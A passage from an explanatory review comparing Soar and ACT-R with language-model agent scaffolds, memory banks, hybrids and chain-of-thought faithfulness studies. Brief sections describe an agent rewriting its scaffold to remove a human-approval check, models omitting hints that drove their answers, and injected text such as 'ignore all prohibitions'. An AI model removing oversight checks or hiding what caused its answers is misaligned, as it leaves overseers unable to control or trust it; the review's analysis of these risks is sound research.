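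TTSE learns from tasks in batches. After each batch:

1. The model checks whether any rule caused a failure.
2. TTSE removes the faulty rules but keeps a record of them.
3. The model looks for contradictions among the removed rules and turns each pair into a TIP that specifies when to do what.
4. It adds, edits and removes rules by comparing successful and failed attempts.

Suppose an agent has one rule to get approval for refunds and another not to, perhaps because the rules came from offices with different policies. If the agent can't tell the offices apart and they are equally common, no fixed choice can be right more than half the time, but an agent that can find out which policy applies could always be right.

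Pei and colleagues express this point mathematically by dividing the agent's avoidable loss into two parts, one from facts that leave out something the agent needs and one from acting badly on the facts it has. Under their assumptions, the first part is at most η × Δ, where η is the chance of identifying the wrong condition and Δ is the greatest loss from acting on that mistake. If the agent misidentifies the condition 10% of the time and the greatest loss is 0.5, this part is at most 0.05.

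The first ablation used the GLM-5 model on GDPevo, a test of business operations. The agent scored 0.095 with neither facts nor tips, 0.192 with facts alone, 0.238 with tips alone and 0.262 with both. Procedural tips therefore helped more than facts. Most of the difference between tips alone and both came from one of the three runs, and Pei and colleagues didn't test whether it was statistically significant. The ablation removes one kind of knowledge, so it doesn't test what happens when both kinds share a store.

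The second ablation compared two versions on five areas of SOPBench, a test of following business procedures. One version stored all its rules in a single bank, and the other used two. Both used the same method to decide which rules to keep.

| Area | No rules | One bank | Two banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Customer service | 97.2% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Dangerous goods | 77.1% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
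| Referral abuse | 97.8% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Warehouse inspection | 26.7% | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| All tasks | 79.2% | 91.6% | 94.6% |

Learning any rules at all accounted for most of the improvement. Using two banks added another three points, about four-fifths of which came from warehouse inspection. Outside warehouse inspection, the gain was small but statistically significant, at 0.67 points.

The two versions also differed in how the model wrote its rules. It was instructed to distinguish facts from advice when it had two banks, but could write rules freely when it had one. As a result, it wrote 69 rules in the warehouse tasks with two banks and 37 with one. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing more or clearer rules, which a single bank could also hold. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that one bank could in principle represent everything that two can, but argue that the division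 makes mistakes easier to trace and correct.

TTSE was also added to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with its two banks stored as the files ENVIRONMENT.md and TIPS.md. For each new task, the scaffold retrieved the ten most relevant entries from each bank. The average score on 147 everyday tasks rose from 74.4% to 78.2%. Some tips specified when to load a particular skill, much as a Soar rule proposes an operator. But a tip is still text in the prompt, so both banks work like declarative memory.

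### Facts and procedures in the weights

Researchers can't find separate sections for facts and skills in a model's weights. One early approach was to supply each kind of knowledge in the prompt and measure how much it helped. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* with 32 models and 13 sets of questions. They used GPT-4 to extract two kinds of hint from the reasoning behind each answer, one giving the facts needed and the other a general plan without the facts.

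Facts helped more on ten of the 13 sets. Plans helped more on one set of common-sense questions and two sets of elementary arithmetic, and on one of the arithmetic sets they reduced errors more than twice as much as facts did. On the hardest high-school mathematics tested, facts helped over three times as much as plans. The study measured what the models could use rather than what their weights contained. It included models such as Llama and GPT-3.5, which may have been too weak to follow a complicated plan, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

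In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Answers to different factual questions depended on different documents, which often contained the answer. Answers to mathematical questions of the same type tended to depend on the same documents, which often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. This suggests that models learn facts and procedures from their training data in different ways, although both end up in the same weights.

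Facts in a model's weights can also work in only one direction, like ACT-R's compiled production rules. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. When the fact was in the prompt, models could use it in both directions, as ACT-R can with a retrieved fact. Language models therefore have a partial counterpart to ACT-R's distinction between rules and facts, but the division is between the weights and the prompt rather than between skills and facts.

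### Is it riskier to write skills than facts?

Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it write to episodic or semantic memory, because new procedures can easily introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Changes to the code for learning and decision-making are especially risky, and in 2023 they knew of no language-model agent that made them. By 2026, systems such as the one in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* learned by changing their scaffold's code.

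The warning is strongest for the scaffold's own code. A scaffold may require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything, whatever the model outputs. An agent that can rewrite the scaffold can remove that requirement, which it could not do by adding an entry to its store of facts.

An agent with a sound skill can still do serious damage if it acts on a false fact. For example, if its notes wrongly describe a live database as a disposable test copy, a correct clean-up procedure will delete real data. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured a milder version of this problem by adding outdated records to the memories of agents that use tools. In the worst-affected system, which combined several kinds of memory, the measure of harm rose by a statistically significant 0.25.

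Agents don't always act on the facts they store. In the same study, the correct value was in the retrieved text in 55 episodes, but the agents acted on it in only 30. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests recall and use separately. For example, an agent answers a question about a user's pollen allergy in one session and plans a spring picnic in another, where the request doesn't mention the allergy. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Any single false fact is therefore less dangerous, but agents also often leave written skills unopened.

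TTSE treats errors in facts as a greater risk than errors in skills. It sends doubtful rules to the TIP bank because a false rule stored as a general truth could mislead the agent in every situation, while a tip specifies when it applies. Danig identifies a related danger, in which an agent guesses why a business deal stalled, stores the guess in a summary and later retrieves it as a fact.

CoALA's warning therefore holds for code that controls the agent, but it doesn't describe the risks of text files well. Scaffolds also need different checks for programs and facts. A scaffold can run a new program on test tasks before accepting it, as SKILL-DISCO does. Because facts can't be run, the scaffold has to record each fact's source and date, and check the fact against the environment before the agent does anything it can't undo.

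## What happens when a language model is connected to Soar or ACT-R itself?

The language model supplies knowledge that people used to write by hand, and the architecture can save it as rules and reuse it without calling the model again. Researchers have mostly shown this in small domains, and the saved rules are sometimes wrong. They have connected the two in three ways:

- The architecture runs the agent and asks the model for help when its own rules don't settle what to do.
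- The model writes rules, which the architecture then runs.
- The architecture's simulated decisions become training data for the model.

### One recommendation in CogRec

CogRec is a recommender system in which Soar makes the decisions and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, fills gaps in Soar's knowledge. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CogRec*, follow one recommendation for a user who likes science fiction and mysteries:

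1. Several science-fiction films are suitable and Soar can't choose between them, so it reaches a tie impasse.
2. A converter turns the contents of working memory into a prompt. The prompt gives the user's profile, the goal, the candidates and the type of impasse, and asks for a choice with numbered reasons.
3. DeepSeek-V3 recommends Blade Runner 2049. Its reasons are that the user's history suggests a liking for cyberpunk and that this is a cyberpunk film.
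4. A second converter turns each reason into a condition and the recommendation into an action.
5. Soar replaces the particular names with variables and stores the result as a rule.

In plain English, the rule is:

- IF the user likes a genre, and a candidate film belongs to that genre, THEN propose the film.

CogRec has to take a rule's conditions from the reasons the language model writes, which are less dependable than the record of rule firings that Soar's own chunking uses.

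The example also shows how a rule can become too broad. The model's reasons were about cyberpunk, but the rule covers any genre the user likes. In the simplified form that Hu and colleagues print, it would match every science-fiction film on this user's list, including the ones that had just tied. It also proposes films without ranking them, so the same tie could happen again.

Hu and colleagues tested CogRec on film ratings from MovieLens and Amazon and on Yelp reviews of local businesses. The table shows how often the correct next item was among the top ten recommendations.

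| System | MovieLens | Amazon films | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogRec | 31.2% | 34.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT4Rec (another language-model recommender) | 29.6% | 32.6% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 29.0% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| SASRec (a neural network trained on sequences of choices) | 28.2% | 31.2% | 19.9% |
| Soar alone | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

CogRec scored 4.1% to 9.1% higher than GPT4Rec, in relative terms, on every measure. The comparison with Soar alone is much less informative because it had about 20 hand-written rules, while CogRec started with about 500 written by DeepSeek-V3.

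Turning off chunking lowered CogRec's scores slightly, almost to those of DeepSeek-V3 alone. Chunking also greatly reduced the number of calls to the model, which became less frequent as CogRec gained experience but stayed frequent when chunking was off. But Hu and colleagues describe no check on the model's answer before Soar stores it as a permanent rule.

### Checking answers before a robot learns from them

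Kirk, Wray and colleagues built such a check into a Soar agent that controls a simulated one-armed robot (*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, 2024). The agent extends their earlier one (*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, 2022), which combines a language model with a person's instructions, search and its own experience.

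The robot has to tidy a kitchen, store groceries and clear an office desk. For each object it needs a goal, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed". The original agent asked a person for these goals. The new one uses a method called STARS:

1. The agent retrieves several likely answers from GPT-3.
2. It simulates acting on each one. This reveals whether it understands all the words, whether it can see the objects mentioned, and whether the robot can do what the goal requires.
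3. If an answer fails, the agent sends GPT-3 the specific objection, for instance that it can't grab the dish rack, and collects new answers.
4. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the answers that pass.
5. In some versions, a person then confirms or rejects the goal.

Soar plans how to reach the goal, and its learning mechanism saves the result as rules. The table compares STARS with an earlier method that filled in prompt templates and didn't check the answers.

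| Task | Answers the robot couldn't use | Completed with templates | Completed with STARS | Completed with STARS and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Over 70% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Groceries | 58% | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Office | 85% | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% |

Collecting more answers without checking them didn't help. On the kitchen task, the whole gain came from checking and repairing the answers. On the other two tasks, having GPT-4 make the final choice also helped.

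The agent can work out that the robot can't lift a dish rack, but not that a particular user keeps cereal in the pantry. Every goal the robot acted on in the kitchen was reasonable, but many weren't what the user wanted. The agent also couldn't tell clean mugs from dirty ones. When Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume a few facts, such as that dishes on the table and counter were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%.

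A person still had to settle the remaining preferences, but mostly by answering yes or no. To reach 100% in the kitchen, the person used 127 words with STARS, compared with 403 with templates. When the robot repeated the tasks, it completed all of them without calling a model.

GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would probably give far fewer unusable answers. It would still need information about what this robot can see and lift, which this design keeps in Soar.

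### Writing rules for Soar

An agent can ask for help at an impasse only if it already has a problem space to work in, which people normally have to write. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) show that a language model can do part of this work by turning an ordinary description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification for an existing reasoning system.

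Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, have the model write the Soar rules themselves. Their system works in a loop:

1. A generator, which is a language model, reads the problem, reference material on Soar and the best rules found so far. It then writes a complete set of rules.
2. Soar runs the rules.
3. A critic, which is another call to a language model, reads the rules, a trace of the run and the number of decision cycles, and suggests changes.
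4. The generator revises the rules, and the best set joins its stock of examples.

The test consisted of 100 water-jug problems. In the usual version, the solver has unmarked jugs that hold three and five litres and must measure out one litre. One solution is to fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, refill the small jug, and top up the large one from it, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

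| Source of the rules | All 100 problems | 30 hard problems | Average cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 84% | 46.7% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example | 55% | 20.0% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, given one example | 66% | 46.7% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 76.7% | 14 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 86.7% | 16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max failed on every problem when they had no example to copy. Removing the critic, which runs the rules and explains what went wrong, lowered NL2GenSym's success rate by 23 percentage points.

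NL2GenSym's reported success rate of at least 86% is only slightly above the 84% that simple hand-written rules reached. Those rules solved all 70 of the easier problems and failed only on hard ones, where they ran past a limit of 500,000 cycles. Of the same 70 easier problems, NL2GenSym solved 63 with Gemini and 65 with Qwen-Max.

The improvement in efficiency is more impressive. The shortest solutions average about eight cycles, and NL2GenSym came within a factor of two of that. In one case, it wrote rules that reject any move back to an earlier state and prefer any move that reaches the target immediately, a strategy nobody had specified for the problem.

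However, the generator's first example was the same hand-written set of rules, which already solves water-jug problems. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve a working Soar program, but it is weaker evidence that a model can write one for an unfamiliar task. The problems are also tiny. Two jugs of seven and nine litres allow at most 8 × 10 = 80 combinations of whole litres, so a conventional search program could find the shortest solution almost instantly.

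Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that water-jug problems may not capture the complexity of real applications. They add that the loop takes a lot of computation and doesn't improve the rules on every pass.

### Writing ACT-R rules from interviews

A model can also extract rules from what people say about their own decisions. In *NL2CA*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) had 34 people drive in virtual reality and then explain what they had done. Language models turned each passage into a logical statement of the form "whenever A is true, B is true", which became the rule "IF A, THEN B". The system rejected statements that depended on "until" or "eventually", because a production rule can't express them.

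The resulting rules ran in pyactr, a version of ACT-R written in Python. Deng and colleagues then trained the rules' utilities on the recorded drives, rewarding rules that led to the same action the driver had taken. They compared literal rules with rules in which the language model had also filled in details the drivers seemed to have left out. The table shows the percentage of successful drives.

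| Situation | People | Hand-built model | Literal rules | Rules with the model's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in on a highway | 53.7% | 25.0% | 58.7% | 12.0% |
| A pedestrian crosses during a right turn | 84.1% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Another car interferes with overtaking | 85.9% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 63.8% |

The literal rules did better than the hand-built model in two of the three situations. The additions lowered the success rate in all three, perhaps because the extra conditions stopped rules from applying when they should. In this experiment, the language model was useful for formalising people's statements but not for guessing what they had left out. The agents received labelled descriptions of the road instead of camera images, so the experiment didn't test perception.

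### Translating and verifying models

Researchers sometimes want to run the same cognitive model in both architectures to see whether a result depends on which one they use. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, tested whether ChatGPT could translate such models from one architecture to the other. They used one simple counting task and made six attempts in each direction with versions 3.5 and 4o.

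They report initial syntax errors of 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R. The paper doesn't define these percentages, and 72% can't be a share of six attempts. All 12 translations eventually worked, after experts had pointed out the mistakes and ChatGPT had revised its code. The typical errors were:

- putting information in the wrong slots of ACT-R's buffers
- attaching values to the wrong objects in Soar's working memory
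- writing incomplete or invalid rule conditions
- referring to buffers that don't exist

The architectures also differ in what they do automatically. Translating a Soar model into ACT-R, for example, requires extra rules to handle impasses, while a single ACT-R rule may have to become several Soar rules that propose and apply operators. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o are old models, so these error rates don't indicate what current ones can do, but the differences between the architectures remain whichever model does the translation.

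Explicit rules also make formal verification possible. A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach and tests whether a property always holds, for example that the system eventually stops. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) rewrote three small ACT-R and Soar models by hand for the model checker nuXmv, but they didn't run the verification, and they left out chunking and ACT-R's random retrieval. Langenfeld and colleagues had earlier checked ACT-R models automatically for defects such as deadlocks and wrongly written rules.

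Chunking would complicate such guarantees because a check covers only the rules that exist when it runs. An agent that keeps learning from a language model would have to be checked again each time it adds a rule.

### Training a language model on ACT-R's decisions

In LLM-ACTR, ACT-R provides the knowledge and the language model learns from it. In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) started with an ACT-R model of a manager who has to shorten a production process by four seconds while causing as few extra defects as possible. The manager can speed up either pre-assembly, which takes 40 seconds, or assembly, which takes 44. Over 15 or 16 trials, the simulated manager progresses from a novice's intuitive choices to an expert's systematic ones.

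Wu and colleagues collected 2,012 of these simulated decisions. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to predict which section the ACT-R model would choose, and tested it on decisions not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.3% |
| Llama-2 without fine-tuning | 35.6% |
| LLM-ACTR | 65.8% |

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The manager has only two options, so reversing every answer from the untuned model would have scored 64.4%. In a separate test, a simple statistical classifier that used Llama-2's internal representations, without changing the model's weights, scored 64%. The abstract claims an advantage over chain-of-thought reasoning, but the paper's results include no such comparison.

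Accuracy here means agreement with the simulated manager, who sometimes decides like a novice, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. When the classifier had to predict the manager's strategy as well as the choice, its accuracy fell to 42%. Adding traces of ACT-R's full reasoning brought no significant improvement in a preliminary test. The experiments show that a language model can partly imitate ACT-R's choices, but they provide little evidence that it learned to reach them the way ACT-R does.

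This approach also gives up a major advantage of the other hybrids. The language model stores what it learns from ACT-R in its weights, where nobody can read it as a set of rules.

### What the hybrids save and what they risk

The reduction in model calls can be very large. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) used ideas from Soar and ACT-R to build their own small architecture for a simulated kitchen robot. When no rule applies, GPT-4 chooses an action and then writes a general rule for similar situations. Training in one kitchen produced 27 rules. They then tested the robot in other kitchens against a version that called GPT-4 for every action.

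| Task | Tokens, asking every time | Tokens, with learned rules | Steps, asking every time | Steps, with learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 54,754 | 917 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| Slice an object | 102,807 | 0 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Clear the countertops | 18,925 | 0 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

The robot with learned rules completed all 45 tasks, and the other version completed 44. These figures exclude the tokens GPT-4 used to write the rules, so the total saving depends on how often the robot uses those rules. Kirk and colleagues' agent has the same tradeoff. Learning the kitchen task with STARS took about 140,000 tokens, over three times as many as with templates, but repeating it took none.

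Clearing the countertops became slower because one learned rule put each object in its own empty cabinet. GPT-4 had put several objects in the same cabinet when it decided case by case. The rule wasn't exactly wrong, but it applied the same method every time.

A wrong answer would be harder to correct in Soar, because the learned rule prevents the impasse that would have led Soar to query the model again. The mistake could remain even if a developer replaced the language model with a better one. Soar can forget rules it rarely uses, but that doesn't remove a bad rule that fires often.

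Zhu and Simmons gave their system two ways to recover from bad rules. If the robot gets stuck in a loop, it asks GPT-4 for a different action. This helps with overgeneral rules, such as one that tells the robot to pick up an object it has already put in the right place. The system also chooses between rules by utility, much as ACT-R does, so a better rule can gradually replace a worse one. Neither method would detect a rule that reliably leads to the wrong goal, because the robot itself decides when a task is finished and receives its reward at that point.

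Readable rules make such mistakes easier to find. A person can change the rule about empty cabinets and leave the others alone, which isn't possible with a behavior stored in a model's weights. Soar is also more repeatable than a language model that samples its answers. With the same rules and working memory, it makes the same decision unless its preferences call for a random choice. ACT-R's decisions vary more because it deliberately adds noise.

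It is still unclear whether these benefits extend beyond small domains. The experiments involved water jugs, a few rooms and driving situations, and recommendations based on simple categories. Language models made problem spaces easier to write, but people still prepared much of the problem. Kirk and colleagues supplied information about which objects the robot could grab, Zhu and Simmons chose the training tasks and the basic actions, and Yuan and colleagues provided a working set of rules. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which Soar would coordinate a physical robot, a language model and conversation with a person, but the project had done little to connect the language model to its Soar agent.

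## Why can the mechanisms not be copied directly into a language model?

Soar and ACT-R's mechanisms depend on properties that a language model lacks. In these architectures, rules have definite conditions, stored knowledge can't alter the basic cycle, and the architecture records what produced each result and keeps its own statistics. A scaffold can supply some of these properties, but only outside the model.

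### The production-system analogy

Production systems began as a way of rewriting strings of symbols. In 1943 the logician Emil Post described logical systems as sets of rules for turning one string into another. Sumers and colleagues give an example that divides a number by five. The number is a row of strokes, and the program always applies the highest rule on this list that fits:

1. Replace a star and the five strokes after it with one stroke and a star.
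2. If there is a star, stop.
3. Put a star at the front.

Starting from 11 strokes, the string changes like this:

```
|||||||||||      (start)
*|||||||||||     (rule 3)
|*||||||         (rule 1)
||*|             (rule 1, then rule 2 stops the program)
```

The answer is 2, remainder 1. The order of the rules matters as much as their content. Rule 3 has no conditions, so if it came first, the program would add stars forever.

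A language model also extends strings, by adding a continuation Y to a prompt X. Sumers and colleagues write this as the rule X → X Y. Many continuations are possible, so the model gives each one a probability, P(Y | X), and the software samples from them. On this view, a language model is a probabilistic production system.

The analogy explains why prompting methods work as a kind of programming. If Q is a question, A an answer, O a retrieved passage and C a criticism, then:

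- Plain prompting is Q → Q A.
- Answering with retrieval is Q → Q O → Q O A.
- Self-criticism is Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A.

All three can use the same model. The surrounding program determines what to add to the string and when to call the model, much as the order of the rules controls the division program. This is why Sumers and colleagues expected the control structures of cognitive architectures to suit language models.

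The analogy describes the rules less well. A production rule tests a few items and ignores everything else. In X → X Y, the condition X is the entire prompt, so adding even an irrelevant sentence changes X and may change the probabilities of Y. Nobody can list the rules, because billions of weights define them implicitly. Sumers and colleagues call this opaqueness the main disadvantage of language models compared with production systems.

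### Conditions that hold or fail

A Soar rule fires whenever its conditions hold, so Soar can save a conclusion and rely on it later. A language model's response also depends on how the situation is worded.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judged sources by how methodical they sounded and ignored whether their numbers were valid. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones changed the measure of trust by at most 0.03, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. A production rule that tests whether a percentage of people exceeds 100 would catch that kind of error every time, however well the source was written, but someone would have to think of the test. The experiment also covers only one kind of judgement, so it doesn't show how often rewording an instruction would change what an agent does.

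The older systems don't always require exact matches. Laird notes that ACT-R selects rules partly by how well they match, and Soar's episodic memory returns the closest episode if none matches fully. Exact matching also makes rules brittle. A rule that tests for a mug won't fire for a cup unless another rule connects the two, whereas a language model usually makes the connection unaided. If a scaffold saves an IF-THEN rule as text, the model can make such connections each time it reads the rule, but how it applies the rule can also change with the wording.

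### A record of what produced the result

Chunking builds a new rule from Soar's record of which elements produced a result. A language model's nearest equivalent is its written chain of thought, but this may not be what caused the answer. A rule based on that text will lack a condition and apply too widely if the text omits a cause. It may also have needless conditions and apply too narrowly if the text includes steps that made no difference.

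Models often omit causes of their answers from their explanations. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a scaffold that saved only the final explanation would lose many of the causes. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

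Steps that make no difference are common too. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one reasoning step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered as well, then averaged the two effects:

Score = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|) / 2

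If changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 10% when they aren't, the step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The step matters even though the others can almost replace it. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance.

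Models may also settle on an answer well before they write it down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared it with another language model that read only the reasoning text. On fairly easy questions, the classifier could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer long before it was apparent in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier and the text reader improved at almost the same rate over the course of the reasoning. The average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones.

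Written reasoning seems to matter more when the model can't find the answer without it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this by corrupting one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, this led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The type of corruption wasn't the main reason for the difference, since changing numbers in hard arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A right answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored the text, because it sometimes corrected the error.

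The most favourable evidence that models use their written reasoning steps comes from chains of lookups among invented words. The model had to find, for example, the word linked to a starting word, then the word linked to that one, and write down each step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) replaced the model's internal activity at a written step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to match the new result. With Qwen3-4B, this happened 76.9% of the time. Editing the step's text, which is the more common test, gave 88.2%, so that test probably overstates how much models use their written steps.

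The rate for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was only 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. So whether the text matters depends both on the problem's difficulty and on whether the model can use what it has written.

A scaffold could ask another model to pick out the steps that mattered, but Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that this works poorly. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the probability of the final answer. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark did not change the probability, while the second exposed a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements. Training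 a model for the task helped considerably with wrong answers but much less with correct ones, which skill learning mostly starts from.

Researchers can instead intervene and see what changes. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that a resemblance between the written reasoning and the model's internal concepts isn't enough, and that researchers have to test whether those concepts drive the answer. Such tests take a lot of computation. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at every step, or 5,000 for a 100-step solution. Soar, by contrast, records what a result depends on as it runs its rules, though it can't trace every dependence on something being absent.

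Scaffolds have an exact record of what happened outside the model, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. This record can show that a test passed after an edit, but not why the model made the edit.

### Control that stored knowledge cannot change

In Soar and ACT-R, learning can't change which memories exist or how they connect. Laird writes that, apart from a few built-in commands and status reports, the architecture responds to the form of the agent's data, not its content. A Soar agent could store the sentence "ignore all prohibitions", and nothing would happen unless a rule tested for it. Learned rules can change which operator Soar selects, but not how the decision procedure combines preferences. Soar can't select an operator that a rule prohibits.

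A language model receives instructions, facts, web pages and its own earlier thoughts as one sequence of tokens. An instruction such as "Never delete files" therefore makes deletion less likely but can't rule it out, and any other text in the prompt can also affect the choice. Jia and Mu's corrupted steps resemble errors that might reach an agent through a tool, a retrieved document or another agent. One type of corruption confidently asserted a wrong answer. On the difficult reasoning tasks, each of the five types led to a wrong answer between 32% and 44% of the time.

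A scaffold can restore some of the separation between facts and instructions by enforcing a ban on deletion in its own code. The model may still output a command to delete the file, but the scaffold won't run it. The scaffold can't keep them separate inside the model call that produces the command.

### Statistics the architecture keeps itself

Soar and ACT-R update activation and utility automatically, and the agent's rules can't set these values directly. Many language-model agents instead ask the model to rate its own memories, as Generative Agents does for importance, so the rating depends on how the memory and the request are worded. Du and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about such ratings, though those results concern judgements about reasoning steps, not memories.

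Of the properties that language models lack, a usage history for each memory is the easiest for a scaffold to supply. The scaffold can record when it stored a memory, how often it retrieved that memory and whether the task succeeded, without calling the model. Generative Agents already calculates recency this way.

Recording whether the agent used a memory is harder in a language-model scaffold than in Soar. Soar can update the activation of part of a stored fact when a rule tests it. A scaffold can record that it put a memory in the prompt, but not whether the memory affected the output. The study of outdated memories found that agents often retrieve a correct value without acting on it, so counting every retrieval as a use would strengthen many memories that had made no difference. Accurate statistics on use therefore require knowing what caused the output, which a chain of thought fails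 to show.

### What symbolic systems paid

According to Sumers and colleagues, cognitive architectures became less popular in AI because they need many rules written in advance and work only in domains that logical predicates can describe.

Production rules work well for a thermostat because their conditions are easy to measure. One rule from the 1970s reads, in effect, "IF the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, THEN turn on the furnace". A rule for calming an annoyed customer would need a test for annoyance, and no practical list of predicates covers all the ways people express it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about grammar. Symbolic rules extend perfectly to new combinations of familiar parts, but decades of work failed to capture the full range of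 English in such rules.

Soar can match conditions exactly and trace results because someone has already divided the situation into separate elements. A language model learns from ordinary text, so its designers don't have to do this work, but the model also has no ready-made elements to match or trace.

Designers of scaffolds can make the same trade-off for part of a task. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. Every step of the calculation is traceable, although the translation isn't. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

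### Numbers in Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are partly numerical, so the contrast between exact symbols and statistical networks can be overstated. Activation and utility are numbers, and ACT-R adds noise to both. ACT-R can also blend memories by returning a weighted average of the values in all the chunks that match a request. If the matching chunks contain waits of 10, 12 and 20 minutes, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it returns 12.6 minutes, a value that none of the chunks contains.

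A cognitive architecture can tolerate noise and approximation, but it uses most of its numerical values to choose between separate items. When noise changes ACT-R's choice, the result is still one identifiable rule that production compilation can use. Laird notes that ACT-R merges two rules only if the combined computation is deterministic. The learning mechanisms can work alongside statistics, but they still require definite rules and a record of which ones fired.

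### Production rules inside a transformer

Smolensky and colleagues show that a neural network can contain production rules. They worked with a version of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Its main operation, attention, compares a query at each position in the text with keys at other positions. The position then receives information, called a value, from the positions whose keys match. They used the match between query and key as a rule's condition and the value as its action. They also wrote a programming language for production rules and compilers that turn a program into the network's weights, with one rule per layer.

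Smolensky and colleagues' main program has 29 rules and completes patterns from a single example. After an example that turns "x V y" into "y Was V By x", it turns "u V w" into "w Was V By u". It solved all 1,000 problems sampled from each of four test sets, three of which contained unfamiliar kinds of input. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their language can express any computation a computer can carry out.

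Smolensky and colleagues had to modify the transformer to make it run exact rules. Ordinary attention spreads over several positions. If two positions have match scores of 3 and 2, the usual formula gives them weights of 73% and 27%. The modified network attends to one position, and only if its key matches the query exactly. If there is no exact match, nothing changes, as when a rule doesn't fire. The compilers also set all the weights, so the network learned nothing from data. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. It shows that such networks can run exact rules, but leaves open whether any trained language model does so internally.

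In 2024, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues used an ordinary pre-trained language model to execute 2,027 production rules, enough to simulate a universal computer. A trained model can evidently follow exact rules if people supply them.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in trained models

Trained models also develop something like symbols without any help. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention:

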